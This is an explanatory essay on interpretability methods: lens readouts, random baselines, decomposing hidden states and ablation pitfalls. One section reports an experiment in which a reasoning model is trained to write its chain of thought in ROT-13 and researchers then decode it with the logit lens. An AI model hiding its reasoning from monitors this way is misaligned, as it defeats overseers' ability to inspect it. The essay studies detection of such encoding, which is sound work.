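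The simplest check for word lists is to compare them with lists decoded from random vectors. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) projected individual vectors from the feed-forward blocks of two models onto the vocabulary. They asked graduate students in language processing to look for patterns shared by at least four of the top 30 tokens. In GPT-2, the students assigned 37% of the tokens to a concept, compared with 16% for random vectors of similar size and spread. In the second model, WikiLM, the figures were 55.1% and 22.7%. The real vectors clearly did better, but the students still assigned roughly one in five tokens from the random vectors to a concept. The ratio was larger for concepts that concern meaning, at 24.9% against 4% in GPT-2.

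In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomized whole networks. They studied sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rebuild hidden states from a small number of active features. A language model describes each feature after seeing texts that activate it. A model then uses the description to judge which highlighted tokens really activate the feature, and the feature's interpretability score measures how well the model does this.

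Heap and colleagues applied this procedure to Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with the same models before training, and with copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. In many settings the scores were similar, and in the largest model the curves for trained and random networks overlapped. Scores fell to near chance only when each occurrence of a token got a new random vector, which removed the information about which words were in the input.

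A network that has learned nothing can produce features with sensible descriptions, but the features are simple. One feature of an untrained Pythia model responds to the word "trainers", whether the text is about tennis coaches, training devices or running shoes. Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens activate each feature, and found that features became less tied to single tokens in deeper layers of the trained models but not of the random ones. They conclude that the usual scores don't capture this difference, and they explicitly don't claim that sparse autoencoders fail on trained models.

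Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues took the criticism further in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) by randomizing parts of the autoencoder while keeping the trained language model. These baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary autoencoders. On a test that edits facts by changing features, the baselines scored 0.73 and ordinary autoencoders 0.72. On artificial data with 3,200 known features, three of four autoencoder designs accounted for 71% of the variance in the more realistic setting but recovered only 7–9% of the features.

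The near-ties on real models count somewhat less against ordinary autoencoders than they appear to, because the baseline that came closest on reconstruction and editing had a lot of room to learn. Its directions start out random but can move during training, as long as their cosine similarity with the starting point stays at 0.8 or more. A vector at that limit can have a learned component 0.6 times its own length. When the directions could not move at all, the editing score was 0.57 to 0.62, compared with about 0.72 to 0.74 for ordinary autoencoders. But even those fixed directions matched the ordinary autoencoder at picking out a concept such as sentiment with a single feature (both scored 0.70). Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the size of the dictionary, since among tens of thousands of features some will line up with any given concept by chance. The same problem arises when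 looking for "spider" among 8,800 entries.

Testing a lens requires a slightly different randomization. Researchers can keep the model's token table and unembedding matrix and randomize the layers between them to learn whether "spider" can appear simply because its vector resembles the one for "webs". For the tuned and Jacobian lenses, they would have to refit the lens to the random network, since the fitting is part of what they are testing.

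Randomizing also takes little compute. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends, among other options, randomly rotating the hidden states at the layer under study. This preserves the distances and angles between them but breaks their alignment with the vocabulary. Twenty random versions are enough for a rough test. If the real model scores higher than all $B$ random versions, the p-value is $1/(B+1)$, which is just under 0.05 for $B = 20$.

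### Blind grading

Anyone judging whether a list "means" spider should not know whether it comes from the real model, a mismatched prompt or a random network. Hiding the prompt also helps, because anyone who reads "the animal that spins webs" will think of a spider without help from the lens. One workable procedure is to shuffle the lists from all three sources and ask graders to choose the concept from ten candidates of the same kind, such as ten animals. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time, and the lists from random networks show whether the real rate of lucky matches is higher. The Superscopes explanations of "Wales" do not meet this standard, because Jacobi and Niv could see the text.

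Language models can do the grading, but the other controls are still needed even when the grader is blinded. In Heap and colleagues' study, the scorer had to predict which tokens activate a feature, so a wishful reading would not have raised the scores, yet random networks still scored well.

### A test with a known answer

In most experiments, nobody knows for certain what a hidden state contains. Fang and Marks (2025), in *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, built a case where the right words are known. They trained an open reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, to write its chain of thought in ROT-13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so "Albany" becomes "Nyonal". The model's final answers stayed in English.

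They then asked the model 50 questions, each about the capital of the state where a well-known person was born or died. One described the astronaut Sally Ride without naming her, so the model had to work out who she was and that she came from California. The model answered 72% of the questions correctly. At each word of the encoded reasoning, the researchers applied the logit lens and checked whether the top token was the English translation of the word the model was in the middle of writing. Because the cipher gives each word only one correct translation, they could not choose a target that made their results look better.

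Accuracy was best overall in the middle-to-late layers, rising from a low level at layer 40 to a peak around layer 58. The answer to one question about the US president in 1905 is "Albany". In the sample transcripts for that question, layer 40 gives "Roosevelt" and "New York" among many stray fragments but never "Albany", which appears repeatedly at layer 60.

Fang and Marks also tried to recover whole passages. A small language model turned the lens's output into readable English, and a larger one graded the result from 0 to 10 for similarity to the true reasoning. Text from layer 58 scored much higher than text from layer 40. Averaging layers 54 to 62 barely helped, but keeping only high-confidence tokens helped a lot. As a baseline, they had the grader compare transcripts from two randomly chosen questions, because all 50 questions ask for a state capital and even unrelated transcripts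 resemble each other. The word-by-word accuracy deserves more weight than these grades because the small model can fill gaps with plausible guesses.

The result is good evidence that the logit lens can recover real content without knowledge of the cipher, though the test conditions were favorable. Fang and Marks made their training data by encoding reasoning that the original model had written in English, and they changed the model only slightly, so much of its internal English may have survived. They point out that if a model developed its own code through reinforcement learning, the code might not map onto English as neatly. The test also used words the model was about to write, which are easier for the logit lens to recover than a concept the model never mentions, such as the spider.

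The same experiment shows that a lens can miss concepts the model already represents. For each person or state, Fang and Marks took the hidden state after the plain English name, subtracted the hidden states for random words, and compared the resulting vector with the hidden states during encoded reasoning. The similarity peaked where the encoded text discussed that person or state, and it exceeded a random control by the most around layer 20. The model therefore represented "Sally Ride" or "California" in much the same way as in ordinary English, nearly 40 layers before the logit lens was most accurate.

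## Splitting a hidden state into a readable part and a remainder

A check against chance can establish that a hidden state contains "spider". To test whether the model depends on it, researchers have to separate it from everything else in the vector. The full vocabulary can express practically everything in the vector, so counting whatever it can express as readable would leave almost nothing in the remainder.

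### Why the vocabulary covers the whole space

OpenAI's GPT-2 small has hidden states of 768 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, each with its own direction. Any 768 directions are enough to build every possible vector, as long as none of them is a combination of the others, and GPT-2 small has about 65 times that many. *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (Cancedda, 2024) lists 32,000 tokens and hidden states of 4,096 to 8,192 numbers for Meta's LLaMA-2 models, or roughly four to eight times as many tokens as dimensions. Deleting "what lies outside vocabulary space" would therefore delete almost nothing. Any model would pass a sufficiency test based on that deletion, so passing would not be evidence that its hidden states are interpretable.

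The Jacobian lens has the same problem. Gurnee and colleagues report that its token directions typically span the full space of hidden states. In roughly the first third of the layers, the directions are concentrated in a small subspace, so a filter could remove a lot, but the lens produces no meaningful output there.

A small example shows how much depends on the number of directions allowed. Take the hidden state $h = (2, 2, 1)$, whose squared length is $4 + 4 + 1 = 9$, and three token directions of length 1:

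$$u_1 = (1, 0, 0), \qquad u_2 = (0.6, 0.8, 0), \qquad u_3 = (0, 0.6, 0.8).$$

The inner product of $h$ with $u_2$ is 2.8. With $u_2$ alone, the readable part is $2.8\,u_2$, and its squared length is $2.8^2 = 7.84$, or 87% of the total. More directions give a larger share:

| Directions allowed | Readable part | Share of squared length | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u_2$ | (1.68, 2.24, 0) | 87% | (0.32, −0.24, 1) |
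| $u_1$ and $u_2$ | (2, 2, 0) | 89% | (0, 0, 1) |
| $u_2$ and $u_3$ | (1.43, 2.42, 0.68) | 93% | (0.57, −0.42, 0.32) |
| all three | (2, 2, 1) | 100% | (0, 0, 0) |

With all three directions, the share would be 100% for any $h$, even one made of random numbers. In $d$ dimensions, $k$ random directions capture on average $k/d$ of a vector's squared length. In GPT-2 small, where $d = 768$, 25 random directions capture about 3% and 768 capture everything, so a split is informative only if it allows few words.

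When there are more directions than dimensions, one vector also has several descriptions. Suppose a fourth token has direction $u_4 = (0, 1, 0)$. Then the vector $(2, 2, 0)$ equals both $2u_1 + 2u_4$ and $0.5u_1 + 2.5u_2$. Both descriptions are exact and use two tokens, so we can't choose between them from the geometry alone.

### Projecting onto the top k tokens

The simplest workable split has three steps:

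1. Compute the inner product of every token's direction with the hidden state.
2. Take the $k$ tokens with the highest scores and make their directions the columns of a matrix $V$.
3. Project the hidden state onto all $k$ directions jointly:

$$h_{\text{readable}} = V V^{\dagger} h, \qquad h_{\text{remainder}} = h - h_{\text{readable}}.$$

Here $V^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$, which gives the coefficients that make the combination as close to $h$ as possible. For $u_1$ and $u_2$ these coefficients are 0.5 and 2.5. Using the plain inner products, 2 and 2.8, as coefficients would count the overlap between the two directions twice.

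The joint projection matters because removing directions one at a time gives a different result. Removing $u_2$ from $h$ and then $u_1$ from what is left gives $(0, -0.24, 1)$. This has a component of −0.19 along $u_2$, because subtracting $u_1$ puts some of $u_2$ back with the opposite sign. The reverse order gives $(-0.96, 0.72, 1)$, which has a component of −0.96 along $u_1$. Joint removal leaves $(0, 0, 1)$, which has no component along either direction.

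Real token directions also overlap, as *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (2026) notes for the Jacobian lens, so researchers should state which ablation procedure they used. Gurnee and colleagues write that in one ablation they zeroed the projection onto each of ten directions, which could describe either procedure.

For swaps, they do specify the pseudoinverse. They compute the coefficients $c = V^{\dagger}h$ for two tokens, exchange them, and leave the part of $h$ outside the plane of the two tokens' directions unchanged. In the example, exchanging the coefficients 0.5 and 2.5 turns $(2, 2, 1)$ into $(2.8, 0.4, 1)$. The last coordinate stays the same because neither token's direction has a component along it.

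The weakness of this method is redundancy. A top-10 list that contains "spider", "spiders" and "Spider" uses three of its ten places on nearly the same direction. In the example, $u_1$ and $u_3$ tie for second place with an inner product of 2, because the method scores each token separately. But adding $u_1$ to $u_2$ raises the share by only about 2 percentage points, while adding $u_3$ raises it by about 6, because $u_1$ overlaps more with $u_2$ than $u_3$ does.

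### Gradient pursuit and the J-space

Gradient pursuit avoids most of this redundancy by building the list one word at a time:

1. Start with an empty list, so that the whole hidden state is still unexplained.
2. Find the token whose direction best matches the unexplained part, and add it to the list.
3. Adjust the coefficients of all the tokens on the list to bring their sum closer to the hidden state, without letting any coefficient fall below zero.
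4. Subtract the new sum from the hidden state to update the unexplained part, and repeat until the list has $k$ tokens.

The name comes from the third step, which moves the coefficients along a gradient because solving for the best ones from scratch would take more computation. In the example, the procedure picks $u_2$ first and leaves $(0.32, -0.24, 1)$ unexplained. The inner product of this remainder is 0.32 with $u_1$ and 0.66 with $u_3$, which breaks the tie, so the procedure picks $u_3$ next.

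The result may not be the best possible list, because an early choice can turn out to be wrong. But checking every list of 25 tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary would mean comparing about $10^{92}$ lists.

Gurnee and colleagues use gradient pursuit with the directions of the Jacobian lens. They define the J-space at a given layer as the set of all vectors of the form

$$a_1 v_1 + a_2 v_2 + \dots + a_k v_k, \qquad a_i \geq 0,$$

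where $v_1, \dots, v_k$ are the lens directions of any $k$ tokens and $k$ is usually at most 25. The J-space component of a hidden state is the nearest point in this set, and the remainder is the difference between the two. Gradient pursuit finds the component approximately.

Requiring non-negative coefficients keeps the description close to a list of words that are present. Without this restriction, the vector $(1, 2, 0)$ would decompose exactly into $2.5u_2 - 0.5u_1$, and a reader would have to interpret the negative coefficient on $u_1$. With it, the best description from those two tokens is $2.2\,u_2$, which captures 97% of the vector's squared length. The text of the study's appendix describes non-negative combinations, but its formula for the nearest point projects onto the entire span of the chosen directions, which would allow negative coefficients.

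Despite its name, the J-space is a union of cones rather than a subspace. Each choice of $k$ tokens gives one cone, which contains the allowed combinations of those tokens, starts at zero and widens outward. The sum of two members of the J-space can require up to $2k$ tokens, so it may lie outside the J-space. As a result, no fixed filter can extract the J-space component from every hidden state. The procedure instead picks a new set of tokens for each state, and any token it doesn't pick stays in the remainder, even if it is readable.

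Other researchers have quickly adopted the method. *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* uses the same limit of 25 tokens, and *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* interprets each direction both by gradient pursuit and by ranking tokens by their inner products with it. Using both makes sense because the ranking shows all the tokens a direction resembles, while the pursuit shows which few tokens can reconstruct it.

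A different lens, or one with a larger vocabulary, would produce a different J-space. Gurnee and colleagues propose to compare two J-spaces by how far real hidden states lie from each, and to call the spaces close if those distances are similar. This is a sensible way to compare how much of a hidden state the spaces capture, but it is risky for comparing how they split the state, because two spaces at the same distance can give different readable parts. For example, the vector $h$ is equally far from the lines through $u_1$ and $u_3$, because each captures 4/9 of its squared length, but its readable part is $(2, 0, 0)$ on the first line and $(0, 1.2, 1.6)$ on the second.

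### How many words to allow

If $k$ is too small, some clearly readable words end up in the remainder and are lost when it is removed, but if $k$ is too large, the readable part can fit any vector. Gradient pursuit makes the second error easy because it searches the whole vocabulary and will find good matches for any vector. Among 50,257 random directions in 768 dimensions, the best match to a given vector captures about 2% of its squared length, roughly 18 times the average for a single random direction.

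Gurnee and colleagues therefore chose their limit by comparison with random directions. They rebuilt hidden states of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with more and more lens directions and measured how much each one improved the fit. They did the same with a set of random directions of the same size. They defined the occupancy of the J-space as the number of lens directions at which adding another improves the fit less than adding another random direction. Occupancy was close to zero in the first third of the layers and then rose to a plateau with a median of about 25, though it varied with the context. They made the same correction when they measured variance, so the figure of at most 10% for the readable part is the variance it explains beyond what an equal number of random directions explains.

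The criterion is a good one, but its result depends on the kind of random directions used for comparison. Hidden states vary much more along some directions than others, and a token direction that lies along one of the high-variance directions will improve the fit whatever the token means. The same study used random vectors with matching covariance in a related analysis of sparse autoencoder features, which would be a stricter test here too.

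Twenty-five directions also don't correspond to 25 separate ideas, because several related directions can be active for what looks like one topic. In one experiment, Claude read comma-separated lists of words. After it had read only "shark", the lens showed "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean". In lists of 80 unrelated words, about six of the words read so far ranked in the lens's top 25 in at least one middle layer, but only one or two did in any given layer. When the words came from one category, nearly the whole list appeared after Claude had read only the first few, including words it had not read yet.

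Gurnee and colleagues call the choice of $k$ somewhat arbitrary. They use 10 directions to ablate the J-space, 16 to split the vectors of individual concepts, and 25 to remove J-space content from a probe. An ablation result that holds for one of these values but not another would be weak evidence about the model. Repeating the experiment over a range of $k$ is an easy way to check for this.

### Concepts that survive in the remainder

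Subtracting the direction for "spider" from a hidden state may not remove the whole concept. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic requested for the Claude study, predicts that ablation along lens directions will remove only a fraction of a concept, because an average over many contexts gives a noisy estimate of the direction the model uses. If the estimate and the true direction have a cosine similarity of 0.8, removing the estimate leaves 36% of the concept's strength along the true direction. Ablation can also entirely miss concepts without a token of their own. The review notes that many models write numbers digit by digit but probably have an internal direction for twenty-two.

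*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) measured this kind of leftover for the language of a text. Its researchers estimated a set of directions that separate languages, collected them in a matrix $U$ and removed them from hidden states for math problems in eleven languages:

$$h' = h - \lambda U U^{\top} h.$$

Setting $\lambda = 1$ completely removes the component along these directions. With any smaller value the step can be reversed, so in principle it loses no information. A probe trained on the original hidden states did badly on the edited ones at many layers, approaching the level of a test with shuffled labels. But a new probe trained on the edited states still identified the language almost perfectly. For one model, R1-Distill, even the original probe did fairly well on the edited states.

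A researcher with only the old probe would have concluded that the information was gone. The model may be unable to use what the new probe detected, because its later layers were trained on the original states, and the researchers did not run the edited states through those layers. Still, a remainder may contain words that the lens used to make the split no longer detects, so training a new probe on the remainder is a better check than reusing that lens.

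### Filtering by singular values

Cancedda divides hidden states by how strongly the model's output reads each direction. The method starts from the singular value decomposition of the unembedding matrix,

$$W_U = A\,\Sigma\,B^{\top}.$$

The columns of $B$ are perpendicular directions that span the space of hidden states, and each has a singular value in $\Sigma$. If a hidden state moves by one unit along a direction with singular value 5, the list of token scores moves by a distance of 5. If the singular value is close to zero, the same movement hardly changes the scores.

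Cancedda sorted the directions from the largest singular value to the smallest and cut them into 20 bands of 5% each. If $B_{1:k}$ holds the directions in the first $k$ bands, the readable part is $B_{1:k}B_{1:k}^{\top}h$. These directions span an ordinary subspace that is the same for every hidden state, which avoids the complications of the J-space. But the directions don't correspond to words. For example, the strongest one in LLaMA-2 mainly reflects how common a token is. "Readable" therefore means readable by the output matrix, and a person may be unable to name any of what the readable part contains. Like the logit lens, the method also assumes that middle layers use the same directions as the last one.

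Filtering the Jacobian lens by singular value would not produce the J-space either. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) expresses the lens direction of a token $q$ as a weighted mixture of the singular directions of the average Jacobian. Each weight combines the direction's singular value with how well its effect on the final state aligns with the token's row in $W_U$. A token's lens direction can therefore include both strong and weak singular directions, and a filter that keeps only the strong ones would remove part of it.

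Cancedda tested whether LLaMA-2 13B needs the band with the smallest singular values, which he calls "dark", by filtering it out of the output of the feed-forward block in layer 3. On 405 English prompts, the model's predictions became much worse and stayed poor until the filter let the last 5% of directions through. If the dark band held only noise, removing it should have left the predictions about as good as before.

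The reason is that an attention block has to distribute a fixed total of attention over the positions up to the current one, even when none of them is useful. Models learn to send the surplus to the marker at the beginning of the text, called an attention sink. The block copies information from wherever it attends, so the vector at the sink should disturb the next-word prediction as little as possible, and the dark directions suit this well. In LLaMA-2 13B, layer 3 writes a very large and almost entirely dark vector at the first position, where it stays until the last few layers erase it.

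Cancedda confirmed the explanation by swapping the filtered components between texts instead of deleting them. The first position is identical in every text, so the swap left the sink intact but disturbed all the other positions. The sharp dependence on the last 5% disappeared, and it returned when Cancedda filtered only the first position.

Filters that spare the dark band do far less damage. After layer 12, removing a quarter of all directions but keeping the dark ones raised the average loss from 2.47 to 2.74, so the typical probability of the correct token fell from about 8.5% to 6.5%. After a prompt about watching grizzly bears in Alaska, the model produced strings like "The EA, a GS, the E" with a layer 3 filter that disturbed the sink, but normal sentences about grizzlies with a filter that preserved it.

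These results complicate every sufficiency test. A vector that holds surplus attention has no obvious translation into words, so most methods will assign it to the remainder. Deleting it can severely impair the model, and researchers may take this as evidence of hidden reasoning when they have only disrupted the attention mechanism. To guard against this mistake, researchers can leave the first position untouched and check whether the model recovers.

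### Size and function

The attention sink also shows why a component's size is a poor guide to what it does. The vector at the first position is enormous, but it is the same for every text, so it contains no information about any particular one.

Small components can matter just as much, because later layers don't read all directions equally. Suppose the next step in the three-dimensional example reads only the last coordinate of $h$. With $u_1$ and $u_2$ as the readable directions, the remainder $(0, 0, 1)$ has 11% of the squared length and determines the whole result. In a real model, the choice between "is" and "are" depends on

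$$h \cdot (w_{\text{are}} - w_{\text{is}}),$$

where $w$ stands for a token's row in the unembedding matrix. That is one direction among hundreds or thousands, and anything perpendicular to it has no effect on the choice, however large it is.

He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, found that such a choice can depend on only a few directions. They took hidden states from an early stage in the training of Pythia-1B and decoded them with the finished model's unembedding matrix, which they had rebuilt as a sum of features. They used half of their test sentences to pick the eight features that contributed most to choosing the correct verb form, and the other half to test those features. Removing the eight features lowered accuracy from 90% to 49%, about the same as guessing (50%). Accuracy was 94% when they kept only those eight, and 93% when they instead removed eight comparable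 random features. The researchers altered the matrix rather than the hidden states, and the task had only two possible answers, so the result shows how concentrated a single decision can be but is not evidence about reasoning in general.

Later layers can also amplify a small component. Gurnee and colleagues fed individual directions into the next feed-forward block of Claude and measured the length of the output. In the middle layers, Jacobian-lens directions produced outputs up to about ten times as long as random directions did. A component with 1% of a hidden state's squared length has a tenth of its length, so amplifying that component ten times more than the rest would make their outputs about equal in length. This calculation is rough, because the block's effect on a direction depends on what else is in the hidden state. But it helps explain how the J-space could hold less than a tenth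 of the variance and still drive some of Claude's answers.

Squared length and variance can also differ. A vector that is the same in every text adds to the squared length of a hidden state but not to the variance, which measures only differences between hidden states. Including the first position can therefore make the readable part look tiny by one measure and considerably larger by the other in the same model.

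## Ablating one part and measuring what performance remains

Once researchers have split a hidden state into a readable part and a remainder, they run the model again with one of the two replaced. If $a$ is the vector that takes its place, the later layers receive

$$h' = h_{\text{readable}} + a \quad \text{(sufficiency test)}, \qquad h' = a + h_{\text{remainder}} \quad \text{(necessity test)}.$$

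The researchers choose $a$, and they choose the layers and token positions at which to insert it. All of these choices affect the score.

### Layers and positions

When researchers delete content from the running total at one layer, later layers can write it back. Suppose they delete "spider" at layer 40, at the last word of the spider sentence. The attention block at layer 41 can copy it again from the position of "webs", where it is still intact. If the model then answers "8", the researchers may wrongly conclude that the answer never depended on "spider". Deleting "spider" at every position prevents this copying, but a later feed-forward block may still infer the animal again from what the state contains about webs. To find out whether the model needs the content at all, researchers have to delete it throughout a range of layers.

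Replacing the state at every layer disturbs it a little each time, even if the deleted content is irrelevant, and the disturbances compound. If the replacement at each of 40 layers reduced performance by 1% for reasons unrelated to the deleted content, only $0.99^{40}$, or 67%, would remain. The lens directions also change from layer to layer, so researchers have to redo the split at each one, on a state that earlier replacements have already altered. The result of a sufficiency test also depends on whether they leave the first position intact, because of the attention sink that Cancedda found there.

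### What to put in place of the deleted part

Most researchers use one of the first three replacements in the table below. Li and Janson (2024) proposed the fourth in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*.

| Ablation | Replacement $a$ |
|---|---|
| Zero | A vector of zeros |
| Mean | The average of the deleted part over many prompts |
| Resample | The same part from another prompt, chosen at random |
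| Optimal | The constant vector that keeps the model's output closest to normal |

None of these replacements depends on the prompt under test, so none can carry information about it. They can still lower the model's performance in two ways. Suppose the remainder in the spider sentence carries the information that the question is about legs, and researchers replace it with the remainder from a text about wine. The model loses the information about legs, which Li and Janson call deletion. It also receives information about wine, which they call spoofing, and this information may conflict with the spider in the readable part. Only the performance lost through deletion shows what the removed part contributed.

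Optimal ablation keeps spoofing to a minimum. For a component $A$ and a set of task prompts $\mathcal{D}$, the replacement is

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(M_A(X, a),\, M(X)\big)\Big].$$

Here $M(X)$ is the unmodified model's output on prompt $X$, $M_A(X,a)$ is its output with the component set to $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart the two outputs are. $a^*$ has no closed-form solution, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent. In principle, none of the other three replacements can do less damage than $a^*$. Zero and the mean are themselves constants, and the damage from a random replacement is an average over the constants it draws, so it can't be less than the damage from the best constant.

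In practice, the measured damage differs greatly between ablation methods. Li and Janson tested GPT-2 small on unfinished sentences about two people, such as one in which Mary and John go shopping and Mary gives an apple to someone, whom the model correctly names as "John". They ablated the model's feed-forward blocks and its attention heads (the units of an attention block, each of which separately gathers information from other positions). For the median component, optimal ablation did 33.0% as much damage as mean ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 11.1% as much as zero ablation. The optimal constant contains no more information about the prompt than a zero does, so by this measure about eight-ninths of the damage from a typical zero ablation was not caused by lost information.

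Li and Janson also compared the methods with counterfactual ablation, which takes the replacement from a nearly identical prompt with different names. It causes little confusion, but researchers have to design the matching prompts by hand for each task. Optimal ablation's ranking of the components was closest to that of counterfactual ablation, with a rank correlation of 0.907, compared with 0.828 for resampling, 0.825 for the mean and 0.590 for zero.

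A constant can still help with a task if it contains something that all the prompts share. Suppose a sufficiency test has 200 questions, all about numbers of legs. Every remainder then contains "this is about legs", so the mean over these prompts preserves it, and an optimal constant fitted to them may too. The model would then pass with help from information that the researchers think they have deleted. Computing the mean over ordinary text avoids this. Because optimal ablation gives the smallest loss, it makes a necessity test, where researchers want to show that a loss is real, harder to pass and a sufficiency test easier to pass.

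You can't always tell from a method's name what researchers did. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), which studies how models recover from corrupted inputs, describes mean-ablating attention heads by making each head attend equally to all positions so far. The head's output is then an average over the current text, so it still carries information about that text, unlike an average over other texts.

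### How normalization rescales what is left

Before each block, and again before the unembedding matrix, a transformer rescales the hidden state. In a common version called RMSNorm, it divides the vector by

$$\sigma(h) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\textstyle\sum_i h_i^2},$$

where $d$ is the number of entries. Deleting part of the vector usually makes $\sigma$ smaller, and everything that remains comes out larger. If the readable part has 10% of a hidden state's squared length and researchers set the remainder to zero, the vector shrinks to $\sqrt{0.1}$, or 32%, of its length. The next block then receives the readable part at 3.2 times its usual strength. With 1% of the squared length, the factor is ten. A mean replacement restores some of the missing length and a resampled one restores most of it.

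Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, worked out what the rescaling does to a prediction. When researchers ablate a head in the last layer, with no later block to react, the logit of the correct token changes by

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

$S$ and $S'$ are the scaling factors before and after the ablation, and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect, which is the amount the head itself adds to the logit. If a head contributes 0.5 to a logit of 10 and the scale doesn't change, removing the head lowers the logit by 0.5. With $S/S' = 1.02$, the logit changes by $0.2 - 0.51 = -0.31$. With $S/S' = 1.06$, it changes by $0.6 - 0.53 = +0.07$, so the right token's logit rises even though the removed head had been adding to it.

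Rushing and Nanda saw this happen with zero ablation in Pythia-160M. They looked at the 2% of tokens where one head's direct effect was greatest. The ratio $S/S'$ was above 1 for all of these tokens with zero ablation, 98.75% with mean ablation and 90.66% with resampling.

Some researchers recommend either freezing the normalization, which means reusing the scaling factors from the unmodified run, or avoiding zero ablation. Freezing also affects a sufficiency test, because the readable part keeps its normal strength but the blocks receive a much shorter vector than any in training. A result is more convincing if it holds with both frozen and recomputed factors.

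### States the model never meets in training

Rescaling is one example of a wider problem. An ablation can produce a hidden state that no text would produce, and the model wasn't trained to handle such states. Its score may then fall even if the deleted part was irrelevant to the task. Nam, Campbell and colleagues (2025) note in *Understanding Task Representations in Neural Networks via Bayesian Ablation* that a second ablation can sometimes reverse the damage from the first. Deleting more can't restore lost information, so in such cases the first ablation must have done its damage in some other way.

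Zero looks like a neutral value, but often it isn't one. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, gave four open models statements to judge as true or false. They paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, one or two neurons carried a little over half of the total effect on the verdict. If such a neuron has activation $x$ on a statement and $x'$ on its partner, any replacement value $v$ corresponds to a dose

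$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}, \qquad m = \frac{x + x'}{2}, \qquad \Delta = x' - x.$$

The unmodified value has dose 1, the partner's value has dose −1, and the midpoint, which favors neither verdict, has dose 0. Suppose a neuron's value is 4 for a true statement and 2 for its false partner. Setting the neuron to zero on the true statement gives a dose of $2(3-0)/(-2) = -3$. This replaces the signal for "true", rather than removing it, with a signal for "false" three times as strong as the one the false statement produces. On the false statement, setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of +3, which strengthens the correct verdict.

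Mean ablation is roughly neutral on average but not for each pair. If the dataset mean is 3 and a pair has activations 3.6 and 3.4, the dose is $2(3.5-3)/(-0.2) = -5$. Ahmad and colleagues found that later components responded almost linearly to doses between −1 and 1, but the response leveled off below −1. An ablation far outside the natural range is therefore weak evidence of how the model works within it. Researchers who split hidden states can apply this by replacing only a quarter or half of the part they would otherwise delete and checking whether performance declines smoothly.

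### When later layers make up for the loss

The opposite error is to conclude that a part did little because deleting it caused little damage. In 2022, researchers ablated the heads in GPT-2 small that supply the name in sentences like the one about Mary and John, and noticed that other heads took over. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar pattern in a seven-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model. The researchers gave it 1,209 prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of" and ablated its layers one at a time, using replacements from 15 other prompts.

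The direct effect of ablating a layer is the change in the answer's logit when everything else stays at its value from the unmodified run. The total effect also includes the resulting changes in later layers. In most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be larger because an ablation should also disrupt whatever depends on the deleted output. In one example, ablating the attention block at layer 18 made the one at layer 20 contribute more to the right answer. Some late feed-forward blocks also normally lower the logit of the most likely token, and they lowered it less once the ablation had already reduced it. These two compensating changes were strongest at the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit.

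Rushing and Nanda extended this to single heads and ordinary text, including a million tokens of the data used to train Pythia. They defined

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}.$$

If a head contributes 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. The researchers found self-repair in models of several families and sizes, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes it more than made up for the lost contribution. Rescaling accounted for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect across many layers, a figure they treat as a rough indication. Self-repair also came from a small set of neurons that normally cancel part of what a head writes. If a head adds 1 to a logit and such a neuron subtracts 0.7 in response, deleting the head also ends the subtraction. The logit therefore falls by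 only 0.3, even though no other component has recomputed the head's contribution.

Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair has a single explanation. Ahmad and colleagues argue that it does, and that it resembles this last case: the compensating components always respond to the signal in fixed proportion, and an ablation merely reveals it. For each later component $r$, they fitted a line

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda,$$

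where $E_r$ is the component's contribution to the right verdict at dose $\lambda$. A negative slope $\gamma_r$ means that it contributes more as the signal weakens. Of 81 components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the response at two intermediate doses fairly well. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked, though they mostly moved neurons towards values from real prompts instead of deleting them.

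This is good evidence against the idea that the model detects damage and repairs it. It is less clear whether the evidence applies to self-repair in general, because most of it comes from true-or-false verdicts at a single token, and the researchers picked components whose output relates to words for truth and falsity.

In a necessity test, a small performance loss after removing the readable part could mean that the model didn't use that part, or that later layers compensated for its removal. The experiments on compensation ablated whole layers, heads and neurons instead of lens directions, but the same later layers process the state in both cases, so they may compensate in both.

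### Clamping

Clamping can distinguish these explanations by holding another component at the value it had in the unmodified run, so that it can't change in response to the ablation. Researchers run the model normally and save the component's values. They then run the model with the ablation, overwriting the component with the saved values wherever it appears, and compare the score with that of the ablation alone.

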